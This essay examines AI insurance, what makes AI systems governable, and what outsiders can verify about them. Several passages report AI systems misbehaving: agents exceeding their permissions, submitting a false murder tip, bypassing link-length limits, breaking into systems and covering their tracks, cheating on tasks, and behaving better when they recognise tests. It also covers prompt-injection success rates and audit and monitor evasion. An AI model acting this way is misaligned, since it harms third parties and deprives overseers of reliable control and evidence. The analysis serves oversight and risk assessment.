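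The obvious objection is moral hazard. A developer that can pass the losses from a disaster to an insurer, or an insurer that can pass them to the government, has less reason to prevent the disaster. Trout accepts that insurers have sometimes made matters worse by underpricing risks to win customers or helping policyholders hide damaging information. A public backstop adds to the problem because everyone involved may expect taxpayers to pay. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism scheme has created moral hazard.

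They reply that taxpayers are already exposed. A government cannot credibly promise to abandon the victims of a catastrophe or let a vital industry fail, so developers may expect a rescue whether or not the law provides for one. A government that commits itself in advance can ask for security standards, disclosure or regular payments in return, and can insist that developers and insurers bear the first losses. Price-Anderson has even brought the government a modest net income. Governments could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private tester could produce.

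This reply is convincing only for a backstop with strict conditions. A scheme that covered insurers' losses unconditionally would make a rescue more certain without making developers more careful. Even under a strict scheme, once a loss has used up the private layers of insurance, the industry pays nothing more through its insurance if the loss is larger. Premiums would therefore give developers little reason to reduce the very largest risks, and the government would have to control those risks through rules.

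### Why verification helps less at the top

Better evidence about a system lowers an insurer's estimate of how often it will fail. For the bank's voice agent in the previous section, ten times as many clean tests cut the premium by 90%, because most of the premium covered expected claims. But in the top layer, most of the price covers the cost of holding money that will probably never be needed.

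Suppose a developer wants $100 billion of cover for a single disaster and buys it through catastrophe bonds. Verification convinces investors that the yearly chance of the disaster has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, so the expected annual loss falls from $100 million to $10 million. Investors still have to lock up $100 billion. If they want 3% a year for that, on top of the expected loss and the interest from safe assets, the developer pays another $3 billion a year. The total annual cost falls from $3.10 billion to $3.01 billion, a saving of about 3%. Investors may also be unwilling to put up that much money at any price the developer would accept.

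Assuming that verifiers could establish a chance of 1 in 10,000 is generous. Ordinary tests cannot measure such rare events, and a catastrophe might come from several systems interacting or from a use that nobody has thought to test. Even with a perfect report on one model, an insurer would not know how many of its other customers relied on that model.

Verification could even increase accumulation risk. If buyers and insurers favour the few models with the best evidence behind them, more businesses will depend on those models, and their losses will become more correlated. An insurer could counter this by charging more for cover on the most widely used models, or by giving a discount to customers that keep a tested backup from another developer.

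## What makes an AI system governable

Private insurance leaves the largest AI losses to governments, which can reduce them only if someone can control the systems that might cause them. An early official use of the word "governable" for AI comes from the US Defense Department. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* describes how the department's Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed in October 2019 that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department adopted all five principles in February 2020.

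The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* defines a governable system as one that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and that people can "disengage or deactivate" if it behaves in unintended ways. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* notes that this is the only one of the five principles that addresses unintended behavior, while the other four deal with bias and human supervision.

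Besides an off switch, a governable AI system needs someone who is responsible for using the switch and knows what the system is doing. The department put these two requirements under "responsible" and "traceable". It runs most of the systems it supervises, whereas a company that sells or uses AI has to convince customers, insurers and regulators that it is in control.

### Six parts that can be tested

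For a commercial system, governability has six parts. The table shows how an examiner might test each one on a bank's voice agent.

| Part | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | A named person has the duty and the authority to act | Ask who can switch the agent off at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, then phone them |
| Records | Logs show what the system did, and somebody examines them in time to act | Pick a call from last month and reconstruct each step |
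| Bounded permissions | Technical limits restrict what the system can reach and do | Tell the agent to email account details to a stranger and see whether the email system blocks it |
| Means to stop and reverse | People can halt the system safely and undo what it did | Stop the agent during a transfer and find out where the money is |
| Control over updates | Nobody changes the model, its instructions or its tools without approval | Compare the version in use with the one the bank last approved |
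| Access for examiners | Outsiders can see enough to check the other five | Have an auditor repeat these tests |

A company can't assign responsibility for an AI system it has forgotten about. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that when its author asks a room of staff to list every AI system they use, they start with the obvious three or four. Then the human resources team mentions a screening tool it is trying out, and the lawyers mention software that classifies contracts.

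Permissions limit what a model can do, whereas instructions rely on the model to follow them. In one evaluation, Anthropic told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted forms several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page. A technical limit would have made submission impossible. But models can sometimes get around technical limits. Several Claude models used free link-shortening services to bypass a cap on the length of web addresses they could open.

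Records also need protection from tampering. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had at times tried to cover their tracks. An agent that can edit its own log could remove the evidence an investigator needs, so the log should be stored where the agent cannot reach it.

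### The EU's duties and Microsoft's draft code

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these parts legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. *Article 12* requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications. *Article 26* requires a business that uses such a system to assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents to the authorities.

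Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed an attack that one of its models had carried out on another organisation's computer in January. A company that deleted its logs after six months might have had no record of such an attack by September.

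The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stop it "in a safe state", because an agent that stops halfway through updating a bank's accounts could leave half of them wrong. The article also requires that people be able to reverse the system's output. This is easy when the output is a recommendation, since a loan officer can ignore a credit score, but people can't reliably take back an email the system has sent.

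None of these duties applies yet. An annotated text of *Article 12* gives starting dates of December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The amending law, published by the Council of the EU, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

The EU's rules give people the means to control a system, while Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, describes how a model should behave when people use those means. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), Microsoft's models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. They must also use only the access a task requires, stop when their authorisation expires, and not hide records of their actions from human auditors. Business customers cannot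 override these rules. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model should fail a task that it can finish only by breaking the code.

Microsoft has not trained any model on its draft code of conduct, and plans to use a revised version from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company calls the code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives alone cannot ensure that models follow them. Microsoft has also asked the public where the language is "too loose to evaluate", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. An examiner can test whether a model stays within its authorised scope, for example, only if somebody has written that scope down.

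Even a model that accepts shutdown in a thousand tests might behave differently in a situation the tests didn't cover. A bank that uses the model as an agent would therefore also want a way to stop it without relying on its cooperation, such as cutting off its access to email and customer accounts.

### How governability differs from insurability

Motor insurers cover hail damage even though nobody governs hail. They can use decades of claims to estimate how often it falls and how much the damage costs, and policyholders cannot cause it. A single storm can damage thousands of cars, but it rarely hits every region where the insurer has customers.

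A nuclear plant, by contrast, is governable but only partly insurable. The US government licenses and inspects reactors and can order them to shut down, but private insurers cover only a small part of what a severe accident could cost. Good supervision makes a meltdown less likely, but the losses from one would still be too large for insurers to bear. A frontier AI developer could be in the same position even if it passed all six tests.

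Governability matters more to an AI insurer than to a hail insurer. Next year's hail will probably be much like this year's, whereas a bank can change its voice agent tomorrow. The AI insurer's price therefore depends on how well the bank controls the agent's permissions and updates.

Governability is also different from safety and from legal compliance. A military drone with a dependable off switch may be highly governable but is dangerous by design, while a spelling checker is safe even if nobody keeps its logs. A hiring system with no logs does not breach Article 12 in December 2026, because the article doesn't apply yet. The same system could breach it a year later without having become any less governable.

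Governability is harder to distinguish from alignment, which means that a system pursues the goals people intend it to have. A poorly aligned agent that can only read public documents is fairly easy to govern, but a more capable one might interfere with the controls. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a loss of control in which a model undermines human oversight, for instance by deception, until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. For systems that could do this, governability depends partly on alignment, and a test of the off switch is informative only if the model isn't behaving well just for the test.

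### What an insurer needs and what a public authority needs

The parts of governability an insurer needs depend on the policy. The mortgage-screening tool's insurer pays a fixed amount per error and mainly needs accurate error records and notice of any update. An emergency stop is less important because each error costs little and the policy can cap the total payment. A voice agent with access to customer accounts can cause larger losses, so its insurer also needs limits on permissions and a quick way to stop the agent.

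Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask customers about their safeguards and governance, and require a structured forensic report before settling major claims. They also suspect that underwriters are too trusting. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in another only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys' questions differed, and a firm could manage a simple chatbot well without being ready for agents, but the gap should still concern insurers that rely on questionnaires.

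An insurer pays nothing above its policy limit, so once a loss exceeds that limit, the insurer saves no money if a quick shutdown keeps the loss from growing. Some harms also never lead to a claim. An insurer can refuse to renew a policy, but it cannot shut down the system of a company that decides to go without insurance.

A public authority needs powers that an insurer can do without, because an insurer can get most of the access it needs by writing it into the policy. The authority has to be able to examine a system even if the operator objects, and to order a shutdown. It also needs reports of harm to people who have no contract with the operator, which is why Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents.

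### Open models and other companies' platforms

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and then have almost no way to govern those models. Anyone can download such a model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and run it privately. The developer cannot see what the copies do, update them or recall them.

A hospital that runs a copy of an open-weight model on its own servers may control it better than a model it rents, because it can keep every log and no supplier can change the model without its consent. Governability is therefore a property of a particular deployment, including its operator and permissions, and not of the model alone. The hospital's controls may be all its insurer needs, but they don't help a government that is worried about criminals using the same model. The developer's last chance to impose its own limits is before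 it publishes the weights.

An agent on another company's platform is hard to govern because several companies each control part of it. Suppose a retailer runs a refund agent on a software company's platform, which uses a third company's model. The retailer is answerable to its customers, the platform holds the logs, and the model developer decides when to update the model. The EU's logging rules only partly solve this. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The retailer would need a contract that gives it the logs, a working off switch and advance notice of updates.

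Even specialists can get this division of work wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment, which was supposed to contain the models, connected to the internet.

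Responsibility becomes even harder to trace when agents create other agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave only a general and lawful instruction, and the developer can reply that its product has many legitimate uses. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map how the people, companies and AI systems interacted, and use the map to divide the blame.

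They may overstate the difficulty for ordinary businesses, since the tribunal in *Moffatt* readily held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. Their map would also need to record which agent created which, and with what permissions. A company could make this easier by preventing an agent from giving another agent more access than it has itself.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude used the form to submit a tip, in which it said it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal notes that the page described no suspect. Claude left the name and contact fields blank. The site's system marked the tip as spam, and investigators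 never received it.

According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered on September 28 that its model had, 72 days earlier, given a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It told the police nine days later, on October 7. Anthropic said that this and similar incidents had "minimal real-world impact", while the police called the delay "unacceptable".

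Most parts of governability were present. Anthropic was clearly responsible, and it had a transcript of what Claude had done. It also stopped the automated testing process once it found the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The permissions and the timely review of records failed. Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not bar it from submitting forms.

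A duty to keep logs would have made no difference, because the log already existed. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police also had a record, which they found in the site's files after Anthropic alerted them, but that nothing on the form had identified the sender as an AI system. An insurer probably wouldn't have noticed the tip either, because no claim would have alerted it.

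### Whether oversight can keep up

Critics of human oversight argue that it is often too slow or too sparse to matter. The Philadelphia case supports them, and so does a simple calculation. If reviewers read a random 1% of the 2 million conversations a bank's voice agent has each year, and recognise every fault they see, they will on average first see a particular fault the hundredth time it happens. For a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000, that takes six months. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, checks a random 10% of renewals once its system works alone, so its reviewers would on average first see a repeated error at the tenth patient it affects.

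At the largest scale, people cannot read every transcript. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search that followed the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests. At a minute per transcript, one person would need about 4,000 working years to read them all. Software can do the first pass, but somebody has to know what to search for.

People may also approve decisions they don't understand. Article 14 requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, but awareness may not prevent it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a concern that people can misjudge AI decisions partly because they can't always see how a model reached them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs miss many important failures, such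 as confusion over who was supposed to check what. A log can show that a supervisor clicked "approve" but not whether they understood the decision.

The objection is much weaker against controls that don't wait for a person. If an agent makes a payment every two seconds and a supervisor takes five minutes to respond to an alarm, the agent can make 150 payments before anyone stops it. A cap of $10,000 an hour limits spending even before the supervisor responds. After break-ins by its models, Anthropic built an automatic monitor that detects attempts to escape a test environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

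Automatic controls stop only the problems their designers anticipated. Anthropic's monitor checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and the Philadelphia tip involved neither, because Claude was supposed to have web access. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That would have prevented the false tip, but a company whose agent has to deal with customers online cannot do the same.

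## What outsiders can verify about an AI system

The argument's third premise is that outsiders can verify the properties that matter, such as how often a system errs and whether its operator can stop it. Outsiders depend on what a company tells them, shows them or lets them test. For example, Anthropic had a transcript of its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, but an insurer or customer could not have read it.

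The table ranks six kinds of evidence about a bank's voice agent from weakest to strongest, based on how much each relies on the bank's word.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Main cost | When it goes out of date | How the bank could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the bank says about its controls | Staff time | At the next change to the agent | Give the answers the insurer wants |
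| Document review | The bank has procedures and keeps records | An expert's time | When staff stop following the procedures | Hold back awkward documents |
| Certification | An auditor found that the agent met a published standard | Audits, and sometimes repeated tests | At the next major change, though the certificate may run for months | Have only the safest product certified |
| Outside testing | How often the agent fails in ordinary use | Computing and realistic test cases | When the model or its instructions change | Tune the agent to the test |
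| Adversarial testing | How hard it is to make the agent misbehave | Skilled attackers' time | When somebody invents a new attack | Block only the attacks that testers are known to use |
| Continuous usage data | What the agent does with real customers | A link to the bank's or model developer's records | Only if the data stop arriving | Send risky work through another system |

The ranking is rough. For example, a year of usage data may contain no attacks, so an insurer would still want to know how the agent responds to an attack.

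### Answers and documents

Underwriters at the insurer Beazley now require answers to structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. Questionnaires are cheap, but Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

Some of the most useful questions are about the people who manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues suggest asking who they are and whether they can explain ideas such as the "rule of two". This rule bars an agent from combining all three parts of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and outside communication). A manager who doesn't know the rule may well have given an agent all three.

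An examiner who asks for documents can compare them with each other. If the bank's records show that it switched to a new model in March, there should be a test report from about the same time. However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit lasting a few weeks can expose glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not between its documents and its practice.

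### Four standards and one false answer

A certificate is only as good as the standard behind it. Trout and colleagues compare how four AI standards and frameworks handle hallucinations, such as a chatbot inventing a refund rule. Three of the authors, including Trout, work for AIUC, which publishes one of the four. They say they used only the published texts and judged all four by the same criteria. Their co-authors checked the comparison for accuracy and fairness but took no position on the merits of AIUC's standard.

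| Standard | Publisher and first release | What it requires on false statements | Performance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization, 2023 | Doesn't mention them, but tells organisations to define and document how they check their systems | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2023 | Names them as a risk in its generative AI profile and recommends ways to measure and reduce them | No |
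| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 | Covers them under a general control on checking outputs, without requiring particular safeguards | No |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, 2025 | Prescribes safeguards, such as filters that compare answers with source documents, and outside tests | Yes |

An airline could meet ISO 42001's requirement by writing down a sensible procedure for checking its chatbot, even if the chatbot kept inventing refund rules. NIST's framework would give the airline more specific advice, but it is voluntary and offers no certification. Under AIUC-1, outside testers would question the chatbot, and the airline would get its certificate only if the results met a set benchmark.

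AIUC-1 is therefore the only one of the four that sets a performance threshold. How useful a threshold is depends on the error rate it allows and the questions tested. A standard that allowed false answers in 10% of conversations would also have a threshold, and a chatbot that answers correctly about baggage rules may still give false answers about the bereavement policy.

The control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* requires outside tests at least every three months. An airline that changed its model the day after a test could run the new model for almost three months before the next test. AIUC also revises its standard, AIUC-1, every quarter, whereas ISO and NIST take years. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it more burdensome and "something of a moving target".

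Besides hallucinations, AIUC-1 assesses how a company protects customer data, resists attacks and has people review outputs flagged as harmful, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The voice AI company ElevenLabs says the reliability part has only four requirements. Two concern safeguards against hallucinations and against unsafe use of connected business systems, and two require outside tests of those safeguards.

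AIUC sells both certificates and insurance, which gives it conflicting incentives. It can sell more certificates if the threshold is easy to meet, but a lenient threshold could leave it insuring agents that cause expensive claims. Its incentive to keep the threshold strict is weaker when certified companies buy their insurance elsewhere.

A certificate also has limited value in court. Trout and colleagues expect American judges to look more to NIST's framework, which is free and comes from a public body, than to ISO 42001. They think certification alone will almost never decide a negligence case, though audit records could help a company defend itself.

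Buyers need to know exactly what the auditor examined. If a certificate names "the voice agent" without giving the model version or the tools it can use, a bank that relies on it may be running a quite different system from the one audited. Brundage and colleagues propose "live" certificates that list these conditions and lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. If the rule were too strict, every correction to an agent's instructions could trigger a review.

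### What tests reveal about real systems

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed tasks, which makes comparison cheap. Running one well-known benchmark, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). The article summarises a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which argues that benchmarks were "not designed to predict real-world loss".

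Some benchmarks have also become so easy that they no longer separate good systems from bad ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on a test of programming. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable at work.

Tests of misbehaviour show much larger differences. The AI security company Gray Swan has launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

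At these rates, the best model would act dishonestly eight times in 1,000 such chances to cheat, and the worst would do so 628 times. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents get such chances many times a day.

Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a similar test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test, and Grok cheated 78% of the time. The tests also rank the top models differently. Claude had the lowest rate on CheatBench, followed by a model that cheated 39% of the time, but four OpenAI models did better than Claude on Gray Swan's test. The two tests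 may have covered different versions of the models. Their results are good evidence that models differ greatly, but an insurer could not use either test's rates directly to set prices.

Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's poor result somewhat supports that claim.

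A persistent attacker could do better than these figures suggest. If attempts were independent, a 2.3% chance of success within 15 attempts would become 90% within 1,500. Attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, but Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing for systems in which several agents work together. Testers corrupt one agent's output, for instance with invented data, and check whether the other agents catch the error or pass it on.

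### Evidence from daily use

Usage data come from the agent's work with customers under the bank's instructions and permissions. They could include how often staff override the agent and how often it transfers a caller to a person. Cyber insurers already use automated scans that assess an applicant's security in minutes, and they work with cloud companies that have information about their customers' security settings. This has made it cheaper to insure small and medium-sized firms. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to make similar arrangements with model developers.

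A log of what the agent told a caller doesn't show whether the answer was true, so somebody still has to check a sample of the answers. The bank also has to protect its customers' privacy, and an insurer that sees only one of the bank's systems may not know that another exists.

Companies can also test a new model on past work before releasing it. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Tasks drawn from real work are more realistic than invented ones, but outsiders who cannot inspect them cannot verify the result.

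### How much access an auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes independent AI audits, and The Decoder reports that its funders include AIUC. Two AIUC employees also co-wrote the proposal. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Typical length | Access the auditor needs | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
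|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with safety filters on and off, plus some internal information | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to bring out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Partial access to the models' internals, samples of training data and logs, past incidents, and staff interviews across departments | Problems the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
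| 3: high | Several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described level 1, at which an auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, as the best that current audits achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use, which makes it harder to submit a specially prepared version. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

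Evaluators often get less time than even level 1 assumes. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology abilities, had an agreement for five business days with OpenAI's Astra before the model's release but got four. A voluntary industry standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power".

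Evaluators with deeper access may be less independent. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Its evaluators could see far more than SecureBio did, but a critical report might harm Accenture's other business.

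Most AI insurance doesn't require an audit on this scale. A $300,000 examination would make no sense for a bank whose agent costs $26,400 a year to insure. The bank's insurer could use an audit the model's developer had already paid for, then test only what the bank had added. But Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so the insurer would also have to know what had changed since the audit.

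### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote, in a statement quoted by NPR, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. OpenAI also lists models' awareness of evaluations as a limitation of its results for GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a voice agent breaks a rule in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 3,000 test conversations, it would break the rule about three times instead of 30. An insurer would estimate a rate of 0.1% and expect 2,000 violations in 2 million real conversations, but there would be about 20,000. Running 30,000 tests would make the insurer more confident in the estimate, which would still be ten times too low.

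An AI system's ability to detect when it is being tested is a more serious problem for tests of obedience than for tests of accuracy. A chatbot that wrongly states that a refund rule exists will usually make the same mistake whether or not it detects a test. Test detection is therefore a smaller risk for insurers that cover error rates, as Munich Re does, than for insurers that cover agents with access to bank accounts.

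Alex Mallen, who studies loss of control at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to serve long-term goals of their own. That makes an elaborate plan to deceive insurers less likely, but a model could still have learned in training to behave well only when it detects a check. Testers can make checks harder to recognise by using real past conversations, and auditors with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it is hiding its behaviour. Monitoring after release also helps, though a model may recognise the monitor. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors.

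### AI checkers with the same blind spots

People can't read millions of conversations, so companies and insurers use AI to check AI. This works well only if the checker catches the other model's errors. Suppose an agent gives 20,000 false answers a year and an AI checker misses 10% of them, or 2,000. A second checker that also misses 10% would reduce that to 200 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but it would catch none of the 2,000 if it missed the same answers.

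A checker built on the same model as the agent is especially likely to share its mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models often failed to acknowledge their own cheating, according to CyberScoop. When a user challenged them, fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong. The study didn't test models as checkers, but a model that considers a shortcut acceptable in its own work may well accept it in another model's.

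Using another developer's model as the checker should help, though perhaps less than buyers expect. Gallagher Re warns that developers who train for the same narrow tests may make their models more alike. A better safeguard is to compare answers with a record outside any model, such as the airline's fare table. Where no such record exists, people should read some of the conversations the checker approved as well as those it flagged, because the approved ones contain the errors it missed.

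### Models that insurers cannot examine

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of vetted partners. In a June report, the broker Gallagher Re argues that restricting access this way could leave insurers unable to judge the most capable models. Ed Pocock, its head of cyber security, says that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced" (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

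Pocock's claim is too broad, because restricted access does not rule out independent evaluation. The AI Security Institute examined Mythos, although insurers need results that bear on the losses they cover. An insurer can also price coverage for a mortgage-screening tool by counting the tool's errors, without seeing the underlying model. Pocock's warning applies best to policies for the developer or for vetted partners that give the model access to important systems.

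Restricted models can also affect companies that never use them, since an attacker with similar abilities could break into any policyholder's computers. Gallagher Re cites data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. The Institute found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on the same tests. A cyber insurer could therefore learn something about the threat from models it can examine, but inspecting its customers' own AI systems would not reveal the threat.

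If insurers cannot compare models directly, Pocock expects them to treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. Customers would then have a reason to choose the same few suppliers, which would increase accumulation risk.

### From a model to one business

Most published tests evaluate a model, but an insurer covers a particular use of it. The insurer can't judge the risk of that use from a certificate alone. Trout and colleagues note that a certified agent trading shares for a brokerage poses very different risks from one summarising a law firm's internal documents.

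A business can also change how a model behaves. Mazeika says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. A bank that uses Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore see a rate higher or lower than the 4.1% that Gray Swan measured. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as testers move from a model to a full system and then to several agents working together.

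The premise is most convincing for a defined job that outsiders can observe. An underwriter can have testers call the bank's agent with realistic questions and repeat the governability tests, such as asking the bank to switch the agent off without warning. This requires the bank's permission, but not the model developer's secrets. The results would be good evidence about ordinary errors and whether the off switch works, but much weaker evidence about how the agent would behave if it found a way around the bank's controls and did not suspect a test.

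## Whether insurers can supervise the companies they cover

An insurer that has tested a bank's voice agent can use the results to set a price. It could also refuse cover until the bank restricts what the agent can do, or charge less once it has. Supporters of AI insurance hope insurers will act as private regulators in this way. But insurance also creates moral hazard, so insured companies could take less care even if their insurers inspect them.

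### Why an insurer might reduce risk

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers could sometimes regulate safety better than governments because they are better at gathering and using information about risk. Their shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains why insurers would want to do so. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. Once it has sold a policy, it also keeps the money it would have paid on every claim that doesn't happen.

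Suppose a bank could spend $30,000 a year to have an employee approve every large transfer its AI agent proposes, and this would reduce expected claims by $50,000. An insured bank has little reason to do this, because the insurer pays the claims. If the insurer takes $40,000 off the premium for doing it, each side gains $10,000. Another bank, for which the same check would cost $60,000, would turn down the discount. Ben-Shahar and Logue see this as an advantage over a government rule, which would require the check at both banks even though it costs the second one more than it saves.

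Price is one of seven tools that insurers have, according to Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance*. Others include contract design, loss prevention services, research and dealings with public regulators. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to examine how customers build landfills and dispose of waste.

Insurers can also encourage precautions that mostly benefit other people. A hidden tracking device in one car makes thieves warier of stealing any car, but its owner pays the full cost, so too few owners buy one. An insurer that covers many cars gains when theft falls overall. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often give a 20% discount to owners who install such a device.

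### Why it might not

Critics reply that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance itself creates. Suppose a bank without insurance would be careful enough to have 20 incidents a year. Once insured, it takes less care and has 30, and the insurer's conditions bring the number down to 25. The insurer has prevented five incidents, but customers would have been safer if the bank had never bought a policy. Trout, who defends regulation by insurance, accepts this comparison, and by his definition insurers have a "net regulatory effect" only if they bring the number below 20.

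Competition makes that harder. A strict insurer may lose customers to one that asks fewer questions. Trout also cites a problem raised by the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. If one insurer pays to find out which safeguards work and helps the bank install them, the bank becomes a better risk, and a rival that paid for none of this work can offer it a lower premium.

Short contracts add to this problem. If the insurer spends $120,000 on a safeguard that saves $50,000 in claims a year, it recovers its money only in the third year. The bank may have left by then, since business policies usually run for one year.

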